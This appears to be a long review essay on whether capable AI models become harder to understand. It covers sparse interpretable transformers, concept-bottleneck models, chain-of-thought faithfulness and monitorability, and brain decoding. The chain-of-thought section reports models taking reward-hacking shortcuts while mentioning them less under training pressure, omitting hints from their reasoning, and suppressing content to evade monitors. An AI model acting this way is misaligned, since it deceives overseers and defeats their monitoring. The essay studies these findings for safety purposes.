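In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained transformers that can be translated into readable code, without needing to know the program in advance. They guaranteed this by restricting each variable to a fixed set of values and making each attention head pick one position instead of averaging over several. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes this as the opposite direction from Tracr, since the program comes out of the network instead of going into it.

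Friedman's team reported that these networks did about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting short sequences and finding names in text. This counts against the idea that readability always reduces accuracy, but the tasks were small, so we don't know whether the readable networks would keep up on harder problems. All-or-nothing choices are also awkward to train, because training works by making many small adjustments.

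### Most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks in the usual way, except that after each step they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which should reduce superposition.

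The networks learned to predict Python code. The team gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do it well with everything else frozen at its average activity. The sparse network's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

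This ratio probably overstates the sparse network's advantage, because any given set of its parts has fewer connections between them. The circuits themselves are better evidence. One of them ends a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

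A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers should close with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so if this account is right, the network should fail on long lists, and it did. The researchers could also make it answer wrongly by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the explanation was useful beyond the network it came from.

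Each of these explanations took roughly one day of a researcher's time, whereas modular addition took different teams more than a year. But the comparison favors the sparse networks, because Gao's team explained three circuits chosen for their apparent simplicity, rather than a whole network, and already knew which task each circuit performed. The team hoped that someone could find the quotation circuit without knowing its task, because its parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the team thought that tracing it without examples of the task would be difficult.

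A small circuit can also do a task differently from the full network. The search can select any set of parts that gets the answers right, including one that the network doesn't normally rely on. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the network's real computation. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. That shows the network needs those parts, but not that it uses them the way the isolated circuit does. Gao and colleagues accepted that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test.

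*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by starting from single weights instead of tasks. It reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. This is encouraging for reading a sparse network without knowing in advance what to look for, though explaining individual weights still falls well short of explaining what they do together.

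### What happens when sparse networks grow

Gao's team changed the size, sparsity and training of their networks separately, which makes their results unusually useful for testing the opacity claim.

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More weights set to zero, same size | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider network, same number of surviving weights | Better | Smaller |
| Longer training | Better | Generally larger |

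The first row shows the trade-off we would expect if the opacity claim were true, but in the second, wider networks were both more capable and easier to read. A wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and there are more options for which connections to keep during training. This fits the idea that networks become hard to read partly because they have too few neurons.

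The third row supports the weak form of the claim. Network size and design stayed the same, but the circuits generally grew as the predictions improved. Similarly, the ResNet-50's units became less readable over most of its training. Each result relies on one rough measure. A larger circuit, for example, may be harder to follow, or may just handle more cases.

The team also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. They estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as an ordinary network of the same ability. A team member called this "a terrible cost" in an online note on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

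So with the same resources, the readable network is much less capable. It is less clear whether the ordinary network is better because it is opaque. Some of the gap comes from hardware, because the chips that train networks are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Some comes from the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and better methods could reduce that part. But some may come from giving up superposition. Even the sparse networks spread some concepts over several neurons, and Gao's team suggest that a little of this may be fundamentally useful. If so, packing features together gives a network more ability from the same resources and makes it hard to read as a side effect.

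To get around this drawback, the team proposes using a sparse network as a guide to an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other at each layer. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network. The ordinary network became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of lines had a weaker effect. Both experiments used networks with four layers, so it is too early to say whether a readable sparse network would be a reliable guide to a large model.

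### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that offers its models through a product called Clarity, leaves most of the network as it is and makes the last step before the output readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the result, a language model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B. An ordinary language model ends with a list of numbers, h, from which a final layer calculates a score for every possible word. Steerling has a concept module between the two, which splits h into three parts:

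h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the module calculates how strongly each one is present. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each word's score can be split into contributions from each concept. If the model writes "Wiley", for example, a user can see how much a concept such as academic publishing added to that word's score.

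The named concepts come from a library that Guide Labs built before training. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. The team grouped tags with similar meanings, threw out incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. A separate network then labelled the training text with them, and Steerling learned to detect the labelled concepts as it learned to predict words. It also learned roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts of its own. In the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts could be active for any word.

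Guide Labs showed annotators only the words most strongly associated with a concept and asked whether they formed a recognisable idea. Across 100 concepts, 55% of the judgements were that they did, and 17% were that the words were incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, people rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names other people had written. The names are therefore reasonable descriptions of the word lists, though not every list represents a clear idea.

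### Does the cost grow?

To measure the cost of the module, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it. They did this for two designs, the usual kind that writes one word at a time and a diffusion model, which fills in blanks within a block of text, as Steerling does. For each design they estimated how quickly the prediction error falls with more computing power:

| Design | Fall in error per tenfold increase in computing, ordinary | With concept module |
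| --- | --- | --- |
| One word at a time | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

As the models grew, error fell faster in those with concepts than in those without, which suggests that readability does not hurt performance more at larger scale. Guide Labs describe the added error as a small, fixed offset, and say the faster improvement is probably exaggerated because the library is the same size in every model and so affects the smallest most. The module adds 74 million parameters to a model with about 9 million, but makes up only about 4% of Steerling's total. Some of the apparent catching up therefore comes from the module taking up a smaller share of larger models.

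The models with concepts in these experiments also cover only about a 31-fold range of computing power, though Guide Labs refer to three orders of magnitude. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing as the largest of them. Extrapolating from the smaller models gave a predicted error of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. But Guide Labs compared Steerling with other developers' models instead of an identical one without the module, so the loss in performance from the module at that size is an extrapolation.

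On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, about 11% below the 57.8% average of six models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. It beat the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. The gap widened after Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6% on six tests, 26% below the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

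We can't attribute these gaps to the concept module alone. Steerling had less computing power, and its first round of training included little mathematics or code. Guide Labs also found that they had hidden too many words from the model late in training, which damaged its general knowledge until they corrected it. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not whether the module would hold back a frontier model, which would be far larger and more capable than any tested here.

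### What the concept scores measure

Guide Labs makes a more surprising claim, that its models became easier to understand as they grew. It bases this on four measures that improved in both designs. The company chose the measures and has a commercial interest in the answer, so it matters what those measures test. The table shows Steerling's results before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

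| Measure | What it tests | Did training aim at it? | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labelled concepts | Yes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether named and unnamed concepts overlap | Yes | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Share of word scores that doesn't come from the remainder | Indirectly | 0.88 | 0.89 |
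| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name | No | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Three of the four measures were training targets, at least indirectly, and models generally get better at what they are trained to do when they have more computing power. It is therefore unsurprising that a larger model detects labelled concepts more accurately. Alignment is the most informative measure because training didn't reward it directly. However, a language model scored it, and in Steerling's main training run it peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts also grew sharply near the end of that run, and again when the model learned to follow instructions. So the improvement seen in larger models didn't always occur as a single model trained.

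The contribution score of 0.88 counts both named and unnamed concepts, so the share of a prediction that people can put into words could be much smaller than 88%. The exactness of the split doesn't prove much either, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random patterns.

A better test is whether changing a concept changes the text in the way the concept's name suggests. Guide Labs tried this near the end of the main training run by adding a concept's pattern to Steerling's activity. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and how good the writing was. The concept appeared more strongly than when the team asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). The method failed on many of the less common concepts, and roughly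 a third never became active, however strongly the team added their patterns. Guide Labs then trained Steerling to respond to these changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The named concepts therefore affect what Steerling writes, though it needed the extra training to respond reliably.

Even a perfect concept module would explain only the last step. It could show that a sentence about Wiley drew on the concept of academic publishing, but not how the 32 layers before it computed that the concept applied. Rudin's bird-recognition networks have the same limitation. Guide Labs acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. In the terms of the opacity claim, the module offers decoding with a direct link to the output, and a partial explanation.

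Removing the remainder gives the most direct evidence of how much performance a model loses by being readable. Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without it, so that every prediction had to go through named or unnamed concepts. The contribution score necessarily rose to 1.0, but the model's predictions got much worse. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage from four options, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

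Guide Labs kept the remainder, partly because they didn't know how much removing it would hurt a larger model's performance. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the effect grows with size. If it did, that would support the opacity claim, even though the system was designed to challenge it. The effect might instead shrink if larger models learn a richer set of concepts, and the remainder would then look more like a temporary convenience. Researchers would still have to find out what the unnamed concepts mean.

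## Do more capable models still show their reasoning in words?

More capable models still write out much of their reasoning, but they can solve much harder problems than before without writing anything down. For a problem of a given difficulty, a reader can therefore learn less from the text than they used to.

Developers encouraged chain of thought because models answer better when they work through a problem in writing first, not to make models easier to inspect. But the text happened to be in ordinary language, so people can check it for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this "a unique opportunity for AI safety" but warned that it may be fragile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

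### Working memory on the page

A model may have to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A transformer produces each word by passing activity through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In a model with 80 layers, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore about 80 layers long, however long the question is. To complete a longer chain, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in from the first layer, much as a person uses paper for long division.

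A model's written reasoning can still mislead, because nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that biased them towards a particular answer. The models often followed the bias and wrote an explanation that didn't mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a later finding that models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that the reasoning these models write is more faithful than that of other models, though far from perfectly so.

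### Does the answer depend on the text?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. On algebra problems, the model gave a different answer with the full reasoning than with none more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

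The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The right answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the error and got 6%, found that 6% wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. On that question, the model was clearly using the written reasoning.

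Two further tests suggested that the benefit came from the content of the text. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model just as much room to compute but didn't raise its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning hardly lowered accuracy, so the exact wording probably didn't carry hidden information that the model used.

Lanham and colleagues measured how much models of different sizes relied on written reasoning by checking how often it changed their answers. A model with 13 billion parameters relied on it more than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight sets, and more than smaller models on six of them. Reliance therefore rose and then fell as models grew, which resembles the first peak and decline in Olah's curve but at a much lower level of ability.

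*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes this reading. Some models prefer a particular answer letter. A weak model that always picks (A) will do so with or without written reasoning, so it seems to ignore the reasoning. This bias largely accounted for how often models gave the same answer with and without it.

High accuracy distorts the measure too. On the easiest science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model got 96% right both with and without written reasoning. At least 92% of its answers must have been right both times, so the reasoning could have changed at most 8% of them. A low score there means the model didn't need the text, but the text may still accurately describe how the model got its answer.

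Lanham's addition problems are better evidence, because the models had to supply a number instead of choosing a letter. Larger models relied less on the written reasoning, and the same model relied on it less when the sums were easier. This suggests that the text matters when a problem is hard *for that model*. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise reports that a task's difficulty influences whether the written steps affect the answer. Researchers still need to know how hard a problem has to be before a model can't solve it without writing out its reasoning.

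### From three minutes to forty

Researchers now measure how well models perform without written reasoning by making them answer at once. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a test on 43 benchmarks ("CoT" means chain of thought). A model's *time horizon* is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

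OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, broke that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on the same tests alongside forecasts from the earlier study, which used data up to April 2026. The median forecast was that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028, but Astra passed that mark by September 2026. At the earlier pace, its jump would have taken two to four years.

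The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump using only mathematics. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's figures.

| Model | Tasks | Human time for problems it can solve without writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 benchmarks | About 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same benchmarks | Probably 15–40 minutes |
| Earlier models that AISI tested | Mathematics | At most about 6 minutes |
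| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | About 40 minutes |

The mathematics figures are estimates of how long strong competition students would need. Astra's score on the 43 benchmarks is also uncertain, because it did so well that few problems were hard enough to show its limit. The researchers' full range runs from eight minutes to an hour. Minutes of human work are only a rough guide to how much reasoning a model does, since the model may recall something that a person has to work out.

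These tests forbid writing, so they measure only what a model can do silently. There is also some evidence about what models do when they are free to write. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes from the institute's tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that conclusion, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

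### Better prediction, or more layers?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. One of the two things they measured was how well models reason without writing. It improved as the *perplexity* of the base model fell, where the base model is the network after its first long round of training on text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

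perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. One plausible reason for the link is that written text often skips steps. A textbook may state a result without the working, and a model can predict that result well only if it does the working internally or has already learned the answer.

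*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without writing out their reasoning. This is some of the most direct evidence for the weak form of the opacity claim, because perplexity is a serious candidate for a general measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers use perplexity to compare their models.

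But Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning too. Astra may be an example. draganover cites a news report that it is a *looped transformer*, which sends activity through the same layers several times before producing a word. Looping 80 layers four times would allow a chain of steps 320 layers long, with no text in between. That would fit the results on the 43 benchmarks, where Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need many steps in sequence. If the report is right, part of the jump came from a design that lets the model reason with less writing, but we can't tell from the figures how large that part was.

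Wang's team also measured *controllability*, or how far a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains. The more controllable the text is, the less a reader can rely on it as a by-product of the model's work on the problem. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

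Controllability is less closely linked to capability. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that larger models were somewhat more controllable, but that the effect tapered off, and that controllability fell with more training after the base model. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can increase controllability. Training on text written by other models can also increase it. The effect of later training thus seems to depend on how developers do it, and differences between companies suggest the same. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on controllability than all the models that were current in October 2026, and that less capable Gemini models also outscored OpenAI's.

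### Training pressure on the text

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, whatever the model's capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and tracks how often the model took shortcuts and how often it mentioned them. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does nothing else. If training discourages reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can either take fewer of them or write about them less.

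Over the course of training, Google's model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% fall was in suspicious vocabulary, and the number of admitted shortcuts probably fell much less. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have mentioned about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second, a drop of only a tenth. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving better, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

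In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the written reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Continued training alone can't explain the difference, since both runs involved it, and Google attributes it to the pressure on the text. The effect came from a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so its size may differ elsewhere. But the second run suggests that developers can avoid this cause of opacity by hiding the written reasoning from the training process.

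This kind of pressure can't explain Astra's scores, though, because it affects what a model discloses, while the tests measured how much Astra could do without written reasoning.

### How much this says about opacity

Lanham's addition problems, AISI's mathematics tests and Wang's results on perplexity are together fairly good evidence for a limited version of the weak claim, that as models improve, they need written reasoning less for any given problem. But people also give better models harder problems. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that a model can only carry out with long reasoning.

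It is less clear whether models do a growing share of their reasoning silently. From GPT-4's release in 2023 until spring 2026, horizons with written reasoning grew about twice as fast as horizons without it. If horizons without writing doubled every year, those with writing doubled every six months, and the ratio between them grew about eightfold in three years. During that time, the most capable models depended on writing more than their predecessors had. Astra's horizon without writing then jumped by a factor of between five and 13, which may have undone most of that change, unless its horizon with writing jumped as well. The ratio is only approximate, because the two kinds of horizon come from different sets of tasks, but this history doesn't fit a steady fall in models' dependence on writing.

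Written reasoning is also only one source of evidence about a model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to cover what people can learn from a system's actions, outputs and "other available evidence". The opacity claim is about what happens inside a model, and written reasoning is, strictly speaking, output that the model reads back.

Even an accurate chain of thought leaves out most of the computation. When Lanham's team asked the 175-billion-parameter model to add eight numbers, the model added them in pairs, wrote "181 + 140 + 79 + 92" and then gave the total, 492. The text doesn't show how the network added those four numbers. Researchers would have had to study the network's activity to find out, as Nanda's team did with modular addition. If a newer model adds all eight numbers without writing any steps, researchers have more to work out from its activity and no written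 steps to guide them, but they can still record that activity.

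## What has been read from brains, and how much has been explained?

Researchers have read attempted speech, remembered videos and the gist of stories from people's brain activity, but they have explained only fragments of how brains produce behaviour. Decoding has gone much further than explanation because a decoder needs only a reliable relation between activity and content, not an account of how the brain uses that activity. The brain is the natural test of the strong form of the opacity claim because it is the only system everyone accepts as generally intelligent.

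### Stories from a scanner

To train a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity when they know what the person is hearing, seeing or trying to say, and fit a model that relates the two. They then test the model on new recordings and compare its performance with chance.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, did this with spoken stories. Three people each listened to 16 hours of them in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. These changes take about ten seconds to rise and fall, during which a speaker can say more than 20 words, so no scan corresponds to a single word. The team therefore worked in reverse. For each person, they fitted a model that predicts the scan from the meaning of a passage. A language model proposed ways of continuing the text, and the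 decoder kept the ones whose predicted scans best matched the real scans. In terms of probability:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

Here P(scan | words) comes from the model of the person's brain, and P(words) comes from the language model. Suppose a scan fits "purse" twice as well as "wallet", but "wallet" is five times as likely in that sentence according to the language model. The decoder favours "wallet" by five to two. Its output therefore depends partly on the brain and partly on general knowledge of English.

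When the narrator of one test story said "i don't have my driver's license yet", one participant's decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At the same point in the story, another participant's decoder produced a sentence about getting a licence, and the third participant's produced one about asking a friend for a lift.

The decoders also missed a lot. When the narrator described a silent street with sprinklers running, one decoder produced text about a man who plays guitar and video games for hours. The first six and a half minutes of the story mention cigarettes ten times, but the word doesn't appear in any of the three decoded texts.

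*Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), NIH's summary of the work, reports that the decoders did much better than chance. They also produced rough descriptions of silent films, and researchers could use their output to tell which of five short stories a person was imagining.

A decoder trained on one person failed on another. People could also defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals, or telling themselves a different story, while they listened. The need to train on each person is now a weaker protection, because Tang and Huth (2024) adapted decoders trained on other people to a new person by matching how their brains responded to the same stories or films. The new person could presumably still defeat such a decoder by silently naming animals.

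### Attempted speech and imagined speech

Electrodes inside the brain give much better results. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, worked with a man in his forties who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Strangers could no longer understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimated which sound he was trying to make, and language models assembled the sounds into words and sentences. The team measured the

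word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the intended sentence

After 30 minutes of training data, the error rate was 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary. In the next session, after another 1.4 hours of data, it was 9.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. By the fifteenth session it had fallen to 2.5%, and it was the same more than eight months after surgery. An earlier implant, described in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), had an error rate of 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

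The man used the system for 248 hours of conversation. Free conversation is harder to score than sentences from a screen, because someone has to establish what he meant to say. The researchers could do this for 78% of the sentences they examined, and the system's error rate on those was 3.7%.

This implant picks up commands for movement, so it works only while the user tries to speak. It tended to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such implants also pick up speech that people only imagine. Four people with paralysis took part, and three of them imagined whole sentences that the researchers gave them. Error rates ranged from 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and from 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two people tried.

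Decoding accuracy varies greatly between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes a decoder that used electrodes in a different part of the brain to identify which of eight words a person was saying internally. It was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Unprompted thought is even harder to decode. When Kunz's participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted, although nobody had told them to count in words. When the team asked them to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds. But the output was mostly gibberish, and the team had no way to check whether the occasional plausible phrase matched what the participant was thinking.

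Jain (2026) explains in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that this is such an obstacle because training a decoder requires recordings paired with the right words, and nobody can collect a transcript of someone's spontaneous inner monologue. Jain used silent reading as a substitute and recorded one person for 49 hours through electrodes on the scalp. The decoder identified words better than chance and was still improving with more data when all the recordings had been used.

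Data and recording equipment also seem to limit other methods that work from outside the skull. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 723 people and found that decoding improved consistently with more training data. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a decoder using magnetic scans got 29% of characters wrong when volunteers typed sentences they had memorised.

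Kunz and colleagues also explained a little of the activity they recorded. In the areas they recorded from, imagining a word produced nearly the same pattern as trying to say it, only weaker, and a separate component of the activity distinguished trying to speak from imagining. A decoder trained only on attempted speech should therefore pick up some imagined speech, and the team's decoders did. The explanation also suggests a way to prevent this. In offline tests, decoders trained to treat imagined speech as silence stopped producing words for it and still decoded attempted speech well. For people who want to communicate by imagining speech, the team built a lock that opens when the user imagines a keyword. It correctly detected whether the user had done so 98.75% of the time.

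### Videos, seen and remembered

In *Mind captioning* (2025), Horikawa generated descriptions of videos from the brain activity of people who watched or remembered them. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model had converted the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Horikawa fitted a linear formula that predicted these numbers from a person's scans. To turn a new scan into text, a program started from a meaningless symbol and edited it over 100 rounds. In each round it added or replaced words and kept the versions whose numbers were closest to those predicted from the scan.

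The resulting descriptions identified the right video from 100 candidates about half the time. When people closed their eyes and recalled a video, the figure was nearly 40% for the best participants. The method worked almost as well without using activity from the brain's language areas. Shuffling the words of a description made it a worse match, so the scans seem to carry some information about who did what to whom, as well as what was in the scene.

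Horikawa acknowledges that the method for describing videos from brain activity may rely on what is typical, such as birds eating snakes more often than snakes eat birds, but it isn't clear how much. The videos came from the web, and the study didn't systematically test odd scenes, such as a man biting a dog. Horikawa also warns against treating the text as a "pure readout" of the brain, because the captions and the language models shape it too. Even a perfect description of a remembered video wouldn't explain how the brain stores or recalls the memory.

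### Donkey Kong on the operating table

Neuroscientists can't easily tell whether their methods lead to correct explanations, because nobody knows the correct explanation for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were three behaviours of the same animal.

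In one analysis, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. This is equivalent to a lesion study, in which researchers see what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games, in some cases just *Donkey Kong*.

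None of these transistors is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each is part of a simple component, such as a circuit that adds two digits, and one game happens to need that component while it starts and another doesn't. The experiment found a real causal effect but gave a misleading idea of what the transistors do, and a neuroscientist might conclude from it that they serve only that game.

Jonas and Kording had a map of every connection in the chip and could record every transistor, so more data wouldn't have helped. They could also decode the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, because patterns across all the transistors closely followed both. But this didn't show them how the chip processes information. An engineering student explains that processing in levels, with transistors forming logic gates, gates forming adders and registers, and these parts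 fetching and carrying out one instruction after another.

The methods used to study brains also fail on a chip that has a short and complete explanation, so their failure on a brain is only weak evidence that the brain has no such explanation. Jonas and Kording are cautious about the comparison, since a brain is far larger and noisier and has hundreds of types of neuron. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

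Ablation has the same weakness in artificial networks, including in Venkatesh's counts of attention heads. It was more useful in the dog network because Olah's team already had an account of the circuit, and the account predicted which photographs the damaged network would get wrong.

### A small worm and a larger fly

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published an almost complete map of their connections in 1986, after more than a decade of tracing them through electron microscope images. Researchers still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from this map, which suggests that even simple brains are hard to understand.

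The map shows which neurons touch, but it doesn't show how strong a connection is, or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits. It also leaves out the chemicals that the worm's neurons release, which affect distant neurons without any direct connection. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemical signals.

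A fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts what many of the fly's visual neurons do. They built it as an artificial network from the wiring of the pathways that detect motion. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, so the model had only about 700 adjustable numbers for tens of thousands of neurons. The researchers set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, without fitting them to recordings from flies. The network's neurons came to behave much like those that 26 earlier studies had measured.

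In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used only the connections of six types of fly neuron to predict that they respond to the orientation of lines and edges and help the fly see shapes. Other researchers had not yet tested this in living flies when he published it.

The comparison somewhat favors the fly, because these models cover only part of its visual system, while researchers would like to predict the worm's whole brain. Basic questions about the fly's whole brain are still open, including how widely signals spread. Studies of its wiring as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) models how activity would flow through the same wiring and finds small groups of neurons that barely affect the rest. Settling the question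 will take experiments that stimulate neurons and measure what happens.

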